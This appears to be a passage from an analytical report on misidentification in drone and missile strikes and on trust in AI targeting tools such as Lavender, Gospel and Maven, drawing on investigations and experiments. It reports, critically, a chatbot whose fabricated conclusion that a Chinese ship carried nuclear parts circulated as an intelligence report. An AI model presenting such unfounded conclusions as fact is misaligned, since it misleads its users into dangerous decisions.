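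Drones raised similar questions about trust before AI labels became common. Modern War Institute describes a 2017 article in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that soldiers who coordinate air support with ground troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when troops were under fire. The soldiers studied included joint terminal attack controllers, like the one in Uruzgan. Some drone operators disputed the findings. The controller in Uruzgan still relied heavily on a drone crew's reports, so people who generally prefer crewed aircraft may not question what a drone crew tells them.

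### How people can show both bias and aversion

The experiments asked different questions, so their results conflict less than the words "bias" and "aversion" suggest.

| Experiment | Task | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identify aircraft, then reconsider after advice | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | How often people changed their answers | 23% of rounds with advice; after AI advice, most often among people with moderate AI background |
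| Kahn and colleagues | Same task | 236 West Point cadets, 702 civilians | Changes to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice | 8.3% of cadets' rounds, 18.2% of civilians' (adjusted) |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Decide whether to approve strikes | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Willingness to approve, by source of information | Greater for human sources; more information removed the gap |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Shoot or hold fire in video clips | 81 Australian trainee officers | Correct decisions, by type of label | No significant effect of labels |
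| Lushenko | Rate descriptions of AI technologies | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Stated trust | Higher for precise systems under some human control; lowest when many civilians died |

A single officer could produce both kinds of result. In an invented example, software and human analysts each propose 100 targets, of which 80 are lawful and 20 are mistakes. The officer cannot tell which are which, and approves 75% of the software's proposals and 90% of the analysts'. An experiment that compares the two sources will show algorithm aversion, because the officer rejects 20 of the software's lawful targets and only eight of the analysts'. An experiment that counts approvals of wrong recommendations will show that the officer approved 15 of the software's 20 mistakes.

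In signal detection terms, this officer applies a stricter criterion to software but has no sensitivity to whether a target is lawful. If the officer became even more suspicious of software, wrong strikes and lawful strikes would fall in the same proportion. To do better, the officer would need evidence that distinguishes the two, and time to examine it.

People's willingness to accept a machine's advice may also depend on the task. Many of the civilians identifying aircraft were nearly guessing, so they had good reason to follow advice. The Israeli personnel had to decide whether to approve an attack, which may make people slower to accept it. Drone analysts can face both conditions at once, because the image may be too poor for them to be confident about what it shows and the decision may kill someone.

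In real operations, armed forces have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to failures in automated identification and to a practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Advice to trust machines less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made the error on the *Vincennes* more likely.

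## Investigations of strikes on misidentified people

The *Vincennes* recorded its own radar data, so investigators could compare what the instruments showed with what the crew told one another. The US Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives the AEGIS system less credit than Kahn and colleagues do. AEGIS recorded that Iran Air Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian identification code and climbing steadily along a commercial route, but it did not classify the aircraft as an airliner. The crew had to interpret the data themselves.

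The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had just taken off. One sailor briefly read a military code and reported a possible F-14. His equipment was probably still pointing at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the recordings show it climbing until the missiles hit. Fogarty's team concluded that a sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The displays may have made this easier because they gave altitude as a number on a small screen, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

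Militaries seldom release detailed records of drone strikes. The 2021 Kabul strike is a partial exception, because two investigations and a lawsuit made public much of what the analysts thought they were watching.

### A white Toyota Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and more than a hundred civilians at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack. In a briefing transcript published by U.S. Central Command (2021), its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said that over 36 hours, leaders at the airport and the strike cell, the team that controlled the strike, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. Some reports matched the drone surveillance and others conflicted with it. The intelligence repeatedly indicated that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic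 State, would use a white Toyota Corolla. According to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Corollas are common on Afghan roads, so the description fitted many innocent drivers.

On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K. At 8:52 a white Corolla stopped there, and a man handed a bag to the people in it. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer who worked for an American aid group. In *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, Khan (2023) used 66 partly redacted pages of the military's first investigation to show how analysts interpreted the rest of Ahmadi's day.

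| What analysts saw | How they interpreted it | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| A stop at the compound to collect a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | Picking up his employer's laptop at his boss's home |
| An "erratic route" with many stops | Avoiding cameras, as ISIS-K did before attacks | Driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully loading things into the car | Explosives, judging by their size and the careful handling | Taking home canisters of water, among other things |
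| Someone shutting a gate behind the car and someone running in the courtyard | Accomplices at a base for the attack | Arriving home |

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a second review and named confirmation bias as a cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that he interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation. The laptop bag had caught the analysts' attention because the airport bomber had used a computer bag, and suspicion grew over the next eight hours. The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* quotes Said's explanation that once people consider someone suspicious, "every activity they take thereafter you start seeing it through that lens".

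A series of small misjudgements could have this effect. In an invented example, the car has a 10% chance of being part of the plot when it leaves the compound. The analysts then see six ambiguous acts, such as a detour or the loading of a bag, and judge each to be 1.5 times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else. If they treat the acts as independent, they will raise the probability to about 56%. If the acts are in fact just as common among people running errands, the probability should have stayed at 10%. Watching for longer makes the error worse, because the analysts see more ambiguous acts.

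The analysts also saw things that fitted an ordinary working day better than an attack. The car spent more than an hour outside an office building, stopped at a checkpoint run by the Taliban, who were enemies of ISIS-K, and dropped off its passengers one at a time. None of this ruled out a bomb, but if the analysts had compared both explanations, they would have found that a working day accounted for nearly everything on the screen. Instead, when a motorcycle appeared near the car, they counted it as further support for an attack because the intelligence had mentioned one.

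According to Khan, one of the people the investigators interviewed said that new intelligence shortly before the strike indicated ISIS-K had postponed the attack until the next day. The team went ahead because it feared losing the car. That fear was reasonable if the car held a bomb, but the case for firing at once depended on the attack being imminent. A day's delay would have given the team time to check the number plate or find out who the driver was. Krebs found no sign in the released pages that anyone had tried either.

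Ahmadi drove into his courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit his car at 4:53. The Americans had watched the car for eight hours but had only two minutes to find out who was in the courtyard. Trees and an overhang hid part of it. The strike cell reported only two adult men. When Said reviewed the video, he saw a child two minutes before the launch, but he stressed that even an image analyst could easily have missed the child. One analyst did notice movement from the house but told investigators that there was no time to react. A CIA drone also observed children moments before the impact, but this is not in the released pages. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

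Expecting a bomb also affected how people interpreted the explosion. Witnesses saw a large second blast and took it as proof that the car had carried explosives. Later analysis found that a propane tank was the most likely cause. Within three hours of the strike, analysts reviewing the footage frame by frame had concluded that three children were dead, and an officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, still called it "righteous". The military admitted its mistake on 17 September, a week after reporters who had interviewed Ahmadi's family and colleagues published their findings.

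Confirmation bias does not explain how the car first became a suspect. Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the failure lay in connecting it with that particular house and car. Rockets did hit the airport the following day, and reporters identified the vehicle that launched them as a white Toyota. The Toyota had been about 200 metres from the compound. The warning may therefore have been roughly right, and analysts may have attached it to the wrong car within minutes of seeing him. What they watched afterwards could test that link only as far as they were willing to reconsider it.

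The two official accounts differ on time pressure. McKenzie insisted that this was "not a rushed strike", since the team had checked the car's movements against intelligence for eight hours. Later in the same briefing, he said "extreme time pressure" had prevented a longer study of the driver's habits. Said also cited poor communication, because the drone teams could give the strike cell additional context only through a chat system. He recommended a procedure for countering confirmation bias. Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) describes this as a "red team", people whose job is to challenge the strike team's conclusions.

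### Four boys on a Gaza beach

On 16 July 2014, Israeli officers' suspicion of a place, rather than of a car as in Kabul, determined how they saw everyone who entered it. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2015) published its findings when its chief military lawyer closed the case. Based on intelligence, the IDF had expected Hamas naval fighters to meet in a compound on the breakwater of Gaza City's harbour to prepare an attack. It believed that a fence closed off the compound and that only fighters used it. The day before, it had struck a container there that it said held military supplies.

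That afternoon a surveillance drone showed several figures running into the compound and entering a shed beside the container. Officers took them for the fighters they were expecting. When one figure went into the remains of the container, an armed drone fired a missile at it. The others ran, and a second missile hit them on the public beach. The first explosion killed one child and the second killed three, all cousins from the Bakr family, aged 10 and 11. Four other children were injured.

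The IDF stressed that nobody had identified the figures as children or could have done so from the aerial video. In testimony obtained by The Intercept and reported in *Secret Israeli Report Reveals Armed Drone Killed Four Boys* (2018), the people involved in the strike agreed that they could not tell. But if the video could not distinguish a ten-year-old boy from a man, it could not support the conclusion that the figures were men. The officers must have based that conclusion mainly on their belief about who was allowed into the compound. One naval intelligence officer nevertheless maintained that children and adults run differently and that he "had a feeling" the strike had hit adults. Running was poor evidence that the figures were fighters, since children often run on a beach and fighters on their way to a secret meeting may prefer to walk.

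Drone operators can sometimes recognise children. Two days before the strike, the IDF's press office released a video in which operators called off attacks because they saw children. Either the picture of the breakwater was worse, or the operators there were not expecting children and did not look for them. The Israeli authorities refused to let the families' lawyers see the footage, so outsiders cannot tell which. Some evidence supports the first explanation. Eyal Weizman, an architect who investigates drone strikes, could identify a child in other footage only by studying the shadows, which requires a low sun. The boys were on the breakwater at about half past three on a July afternoon, when the sun was still high.

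The belief that the compound was closed was easier to check than the boys' ages. Personnel told investigators they had assumed only Hamas members would enter it, according to Al Mezan (2018), a human rights group in Gaza that appealed against the closing of the case. One officer said he had confirmed this with an intelligence officer before the attack. The navy's chief intelligence officer, however, testified that the entrance had been unguarded that day, so the area was not closed to civilians. Another officer said the fence dated from an assessment made before the war, and that the previous day's strike might have destroyed it. Krebs found no indication that anyone used the drones to check the fence. If it was down, the IDF may have destroyed it and then treated the boys' presence in the compound as proof that they were fighters.

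After the first missile, the team radioed a superior to ask where the closed military area ended, because the survivors were running towards umbrellas and tents that civilians used. The team apparently got no answer. The second missile followed about 30 seconds after the first. A naval officer recalled that the boys were still inside the compound when the second missile was fired and outside when it landed, which matches the official finding.

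The question shows that the team worried about hitting civilians, but its doubt was about the beach and the people on it. Nothing in the published testimony suggests that anyone reconsidered whether the running figures were fighters. The officer who coordinated the attack, a veteran of hundreds of others, said he still remembered this one because the intelligence had been the opposite of the truth. The military lawyer found the strike lawful, given what the officers believed at the time.

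### Uruzgan, Kunduz and an aid convoy

In Uruzgan in 2010, by contrast, analysts did report children, but the crew's description of the passengers prevailed. *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the crew first called the people in the vehicles "individuals", "passengers" and "guys" before settling on "MAMs" (military-aged males). Holder explains that the word mattered because, to present a strike as permissible, the crew and the soldiers needed to identify weapons, find military-aged males and describe the vehicles' movements as tactical manoeuvring. Each woman or child they counted weakened that case.

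Major General McHale concluded that the crew had led the ground commander to believe that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The pilot had mentioned "possible children" before the crew settled on early teens, so the information weakened gradually. The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths* quotes McHale's finding that the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", which treats the problem more as one of conduct than of perception.

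The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz involved a crewed gunship whose crew was looking for a building instead of a person. The American military's investigation found that, after the aircraft took defensive measures, its sensors led the crew to an empty field. Soldiers on the ground had described the target only as a large building, and about 300 metres from the field the crew found one, which was the hospital. The navigator questioned the distance. A sensor operator then returned to the original coordinates and found another large compound, which was the real target, and pointed out that nobody at the first building was doing anything hostile.

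The crew therefore had two candidate compounds and good reason to doubt the one it had found first. It asked for a better description and learned that the target had an "arch-shaped gate". At the hospital, the crew saw a gate with a covered overhang and decided after some discussion that this counted as an arch. The description could help distinguish the two compounds only if the crew looked for an arch at both. Krebs suggests that the vague description encouraged confirmation bias, because the crew searched for a matching gate and not for armed men. The military attributed the strike to "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures". Its investigators listed twelve technical failures, including the loss of the aircraft's ability to transmit video and receive electronic messages.

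On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, and killed seven aid workers in Gaza. The IDF published its findings four days later. Its forces had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars were escorting, and then what they took to be a second. When the cars left the warehouse where the trucks had unloaded, a commander wrongly assumed that the gunmen were inside the cars and that they belonged to Hamas. The charity had arranged the journey with the army, but the officers who approved the attack did not realise that these were its cars. The cars had logos on their roofs, but the drone's camera could not show them at night.

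The suspicion had some basis, because there had been an armed man on the convoy. The mistake was to apply his label to whoever was in the cars. The IDF blamed misidentification and errors in decision-making, but it also said that the strikes had seriously violated its procedures, and it dismissed two officers. Either better image interpretation or following the existing rules might have saved the aid workers.

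### How common is misidentification?

Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the US military, had access to records that outsiders lack. He found that American operations in Afghanistan killed civilians mainly because troops either mistook them for fighters or attacked real fighters without noticing civilians nearby. In a study whose unclassified summary appeared in 2013, he also found that, over one year of the war, drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft, even though drones can watch a target for longer. The comparison does not separate misidentification from other causes of civilian casualties, and the drones and crewed aircraft may have attacked different kinds of target.

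The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. The military cited misidentification in only about 4% of cases. At the sites that reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured civilians. The reporters did not choose the sites at random, so 17% is not an estimate for the whole war. Still, one would expect the military to undercount misidentification. Attackers may see on the video that a strike hit a bystander near a real fighter, but if they mistook a farmer for a fighter, they will record his death as a successful strike on a fighter unless someone on the ground objects.

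A later case in Syria followed this pattern. American forces believed they had killed a senior al-Qaeda figure, but local people reported the death of Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer who died beside his sheep. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, the military opened an inquiry only as doubts grew about the victim's identity. An official then acknowledged that the military was no longer confident it had killed the al-Qaeda member.

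Documents leaked to The Intercept contain a much higher figure. Nearly nine out of ten people who died in airstrikes during five months of one operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. But they were not necessarily all misidentified. The figure could include bystanders the attackers never noticed and fighters who were with the target.

These numbers do not give the probability that a drone team will misidentify a person it is watching. To calculate that, researchers would also need to know how many people the team correctly identified as fighters and how many civilians it watched and correctly left alone. Militaries rarely publish the first number and may not record the second. The available records show that misidentification recurs and that official counts probably miss much of it, but researchers cannot use them to calculate an error rate to compare with the percentages from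 laboratory experiments.

### Biases that investigators named and biases that scholars inferred

Official investigators and scholars have often explained the same strike differently. Among these cases, the clearest official statements that an expectation distorted the evidence concern Kabul and the *Vincennes*.

| Case | Official explanation | Scholars' interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
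| *Vincennes*, 1988 | "Scenario fulfillment" and stress | Crew rejected correct data from the system (Kahn and colleagues) | Displays that did not show climb or descent directly |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Crew downplayed contrary information; poor training and communication | Soldiers and crew built a case for a strike they wanted (Holder) | Messages that passed through several people |
| Gaza beach, 2014 | Mistaken identification, reasonable in the circumstances | Confirmation, representativeness and availability bias (Krebs) | Limits of the camera; outdated information about the fence |
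| Kunduz, 2015 | Human, process and equipment failures | Confirmation bias (Krebs) | A vague description of the target |
| Kabul, 2021 | Confirmation bias and poor communication | Anchoring, representativeness and availability bias as well (Krebs) | Time pressure; a partly hidden courtyard |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | Misidentification and breach of procedures | | Officers unaware of whose cars they were |

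Krebs's interpretations are plausible but hard to test. In Gaza, officers who expected Hamas fighters mistook the boys for them, which fits confirmation bias. The mistake also fits availability bias, if the officers had a recent attack in mind, and representativeness bias, if the boys resembled fighters from a training exercise. All three biases predict the same misidentification, so the published testimony is not enough to distinguish them. The distinction might matter for training, because reminding officers how children have looked in past footage could reduce representativeness bias but would do little about a wrong report that a compound is closed.

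Said and Fogarty could question witnesses and see classified evidence, which gives an official finding of bias more weight in one respect. But like Krebs, they had difficulty working out what people were thinking, and they worked for the military they were investigating. Confirmation bias is a fairly comfortable explanation for an institution, since it can make a deadly mistake seem like an understandable human lapse. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the errors in Kabul are hard to treat as honest mistakes of the moment, because a drone strike requires complex analysis, unlike a split-second decision at a checkpoint. Micah Zenko, a political scientist, told The Intercept that such reviews keep recommending the same improvements while avoiding the quality of the intelligence. He also saw a role for psychology, saying that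 the warnings of another attack had primed everyone to look for a car bomb.

### Errors without a comparison group

These investigations begin because a strike went wrong, and causes are hard to identify without successful strikes for comparison. Suppose analysts had a strong prior expectation in 90% of strikes that hit the wrong person and in 90% of correct strikes. The expectation would then not distinguish the failures from the successes. McKenzie mentioned a successful strike in Nangarhar province that took place two days before the one in Kabul. Without knowing how its analysts reasoned, nobody can say whether they were more careful or reasoned the same way and happened to be right.

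The errors that come to light are also an unrepresentative sample. Foreign journalists could reach Ahmadi's street within days, and others watched the attack on the Gaza beach from their hotels. Zenko estimates that the United States has carried out 350 to 400 strikes in Pakistan for which there is no documentary evidence of this kind. If mistakes in remote places have different causes, such as poorer intelligence or older cameras, the well-known cases will give a misleading picture of what usually goes wrong.

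Knowing the outcome also makes an investigator a poor judge of how obvious the truth was at the time. Anyone who knows that the jugs in Ahmadi's car held water will find it absurd that analysts thought of explosives. Had there been a bomb, a training course might have used the same observations about careful loading and a winding route as examples of good analysis. Similarly, Said knew where and when to look for the child in the courtyard, but the people watching live did not. This does not excuse the strike, since a team that cannot see into a courtyard could assume that a family home contains a family.

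Mistaken strikes can also have more practical explanations than bias. A crew that cannot receive messages will miss corrections however open-minded it is, and a team that believes a bomb is minutes from the airport may sensibly accept weaker evidence than usual. Sometimes the military creates the time pressure itself. The Los Angeles Times reported that a Marine battalion in Helmand had revised its procedures to speed up strikes and prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from video analysts. The battalion had decided beforehand that analysts' doubts should not hold up a strike, so an investigator who found that marines had ignored such doubts might mistake the effect of this policy for confirmation bias.

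The military could separate some of these causes by showing its Kabul footage to new analysts and warning only half of them about the white Corolla. If the warned analysts were much more likely to see explosives in Ahmadi's car, expectation would be a likely cause. If both groups saw explosives, the footage itself would be the more likely cause. Repeating the test with footage of ordinary drivers and real attackers would show how often the warning led analysts to suspect innocent people and how often it helped them identify attackers.

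## What is known about AI targeting systems in use

Armed forces that use targeting software say that a person approves every strike, but they publish little about what that person does before approving it. Official inquiries are usually the best evidence, because investigators can read system logs and question crews. Other official statements mostly describe the rules. Anonymous officers may describe what happens in practice, but readers can't check what jobs they held or why they are talking. When no witness has spoken, commentators infer what happened from how such systems normally work.

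### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system has the most thorough official documentation. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. A British military inquiry found that the software had misclassified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft gave no valid reply to the battery's electronic identification signal, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the inquiry, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

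In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real attacks.

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot as their example of a commission error. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado followed the system's wrong classification because the Army had trained them to follow its classifications. They also had little time and no clear evidence against it, so the fault may lie more with their training and procedures than with their judgement.

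### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender, which proposes people. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) classifies both as decision-support systems because people make the final decisions. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarizes the allegation as personnel serving as a "rubber stamp" for a system that erred up to 10% of the time.

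Confirming that a target is male would catch some mistakes, such as targeting a woman who now has a fighter's old phone. But, like the label "military-aged male" in Uruzgan, this check can't distinguish a fighter from any other man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Its description of Lavender contradicts the six officers' account. The two accounts conflict less about human review, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. The officers knew their own work directly, but six people can't establish how the whole army behaved.

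The error rate that commanders accepted may matter more than the 20-second figure, which attracted a lot of attention. According to the officers, Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants, and the number it marked depended on where the army set the threshold. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the system also marked civil defence workers and police. The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% correct. At one point the system had marked some 37,000 people. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, though not everyone who was marked was attacked.

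A commander who approves a list knowing that one name in ten is wrong has accepted that error rate rather than overestimated the software. That decision may be unlawful or immoral, but a warning about automation bias wouldn't change it. The officer with 20 seconds per name is in a different position, because correcting a 10% error rate requires the time and evidence to tell which names are wrong.

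### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure that Georgia Tech quotes. They used the Maven Smart System together with Claude, an Anthropic language model that helps planners sort information and set priorities. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest how to attack a target, including which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs.

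EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg's sources were people involved in an internal Pentagon review.

A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each target depends on how many teams shared the work. Fifty teams dividing the targets over 24 hours could have spent more than an hour on each. American analysts had also prepared many of the targets over years. Faster list-making could give reviewers more time for checking, unless commanders use the time saved to attack more targets. The published figures don't show which happened.

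Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If accurate, this account rules out a fully automatic attack, but it doesn't cover how often commanders rejected a target or whether they looked at anything besides Maven's summary.

### The strike on a school in Minab

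On the first day, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had struck the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, when EconoTimes reported on it, so most explanations of the strike rely on unnamed officials.

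The mistake began years before the war. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The American target database still listed the site as a military facility. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry's core finding was that the error resulted from outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service.

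Some American analysts had noticed the changes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's finding that their observations never reached the main targeting database. Their correct reading of the images therefore did not reach the people choosing targets. Similarly, the drone crew in Uruzgan failed to pass on the video analysts' doubts.

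Reviewers had later chances to catch the error. Albergotti explains that people normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can request a computer comparison of old and new images if something looks wrong. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. Without older images, a reviewer who saw walls and buildings inside a known base would have had little reason to suspect a school. An internet search might have helped more, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Bloomberg reported that the military's civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

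CNN's sources allege that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development software, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the allegations are true, the commanders knew the data was old and accepted the risk.

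AI's part in the strike is less certain. In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign, blamed the people who had built the target lists and argued that software would have been more likely to spot the school. Their account relied partly on how the military usually prepares such strikes. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

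These accounts are compatible. People recorded the site as military and failed to update the record, Maven recommended the site based on that record, and people approved the attack.

| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | UN fact-finding mission | Official finding |
| The school had been visibly separate from the base for years | Reporters and experts who studied satellite images | Images that outsiders can check |
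| The database still listed the site as military | Officials speaking to several news organisations | Anonymous witnesses |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | CNN's sources | Anonymous witnesses |
| Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted it too much | Bloomberg's sources | Anonymous witnesses |
| A person made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired American general | Inference by a named expert |

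The wrong database entry is the best-supported cause of the strike. It would also have misled planners who worked on paper, so the strike could have happened without AI. The evidence that human review failed is nearly as strong, because anyone who compared images could have seen the school's entrances and play area. Reports differ on whether reviewers missed the problem or commanders ignored it. Excessive trust in Maven may have contributed, but this is the opinion of unnamed people involved in the internal Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg, and nobody has published evidence of how the staff used the system.

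If CNN's account is right, commanders also relied too little on one automated cue, the warning about old data. Dixon and Wickens's work on false alarms suggests a possible reason. If most entries on the list were old, the warning would have appeared constantly, and staff would have learned to dismiss it. CNN's sources blame haste instead, though both could have contributed.

Officials could have given a fuller explanation much earlier. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Cohen reports that officials completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment within a week. The third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon was in "damage control". An American official replied that an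 independent investigation had replaced the third stage, because the review should not involve agencies that might have had a role in the strike. This argument has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency normally does the third-stage review and its coding was apparently wrong. But it doesn't explain why the findings were still unpublished months after investigators submitted them in April.

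Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. But it can't correct the authoritative database, so an error it flags stays there until a person fixes it.

### How a database entry acts as a label

Like "military-aged male", a category in a target database is a label, but it can last much longer. Drone crews label people while watching them. Whoever categorised the Minab site probably did so correctly when it was still part of a base, but the site later changed, which made the label wrong.

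In a hypothetical list of 1,000 military targets, if 1% of the sites still in military use switched to civilian use each year and none switched back, about 96 entries would be wrong after ten years without updates, even if analysts had classified every site correctly at the time. The date of an entry therefore helps a reviewer judge how far to trust it, and a reviewer who sees only the category lacks that information.

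The label also changes the question a reviewer asks. A reviewer with an unlabelled satellite image has to work out what the building is, but one who sees an entry marked "Revolutionary Guard facility" is more likely to ask whether anything rules that out. The reviewer can then mistake the wall around a school for a barracks wall, or an open yard for a parade ground. Similarly, in the MITRE experiment, image analysts who received a wrong hypothesis often interpreted contradictory data as support for it.

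Copies of a database entry can also lead a commander to count the same evidence several times. An analyst's summary, a map and a software recommendation may all describe a building as military because the category in each came from the same database. A language model that summarises these documents could make the shared source harder to notice if it leaves out where each statement came from. No public evidence shows that this happened at Minab.

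People watching drone video have a live picture alongside the label, and they might still see a child walk into view. But planners can send a cruise missile to coordinates from a database without anyone watching the place when it lands, so reviewing the database entry may be the last chance to notice a mistake.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN reported, citing four anonymous sources, that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear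 weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN account of commanders preparing to stop a ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the boarding.

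CNN did not name these officials or explain what made them suspicious. The officials caught the error by checking the intelligence behind the report. Rereading the report might not have helped, because it looked like any other intelligence report. One source called the report "entirely false". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, so the account has no official confirmation.

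Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That reasonably describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted a wrong answer without checking it properly, although CNN did not report how accurate the chatbot had been on earlier questions or whether the manifest clearly contradicted it. It fits the commanders less well. Officials discovered the AI's role only at the last moment, so the commanders probably thought they were trusting a human analyst and had no reason to apply any doubts they had about chatbots.

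Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford University researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. Schneider did not witness this incident.

A boarding party would have seen the cargo, a check that a missile strike lacks, but by then the boarding might already have caused a confrontation with China. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting. The incident shows that review can work, but nobody outside the military knows how many similar reports were accepted without being checked.

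### Which records would reveal automation bias

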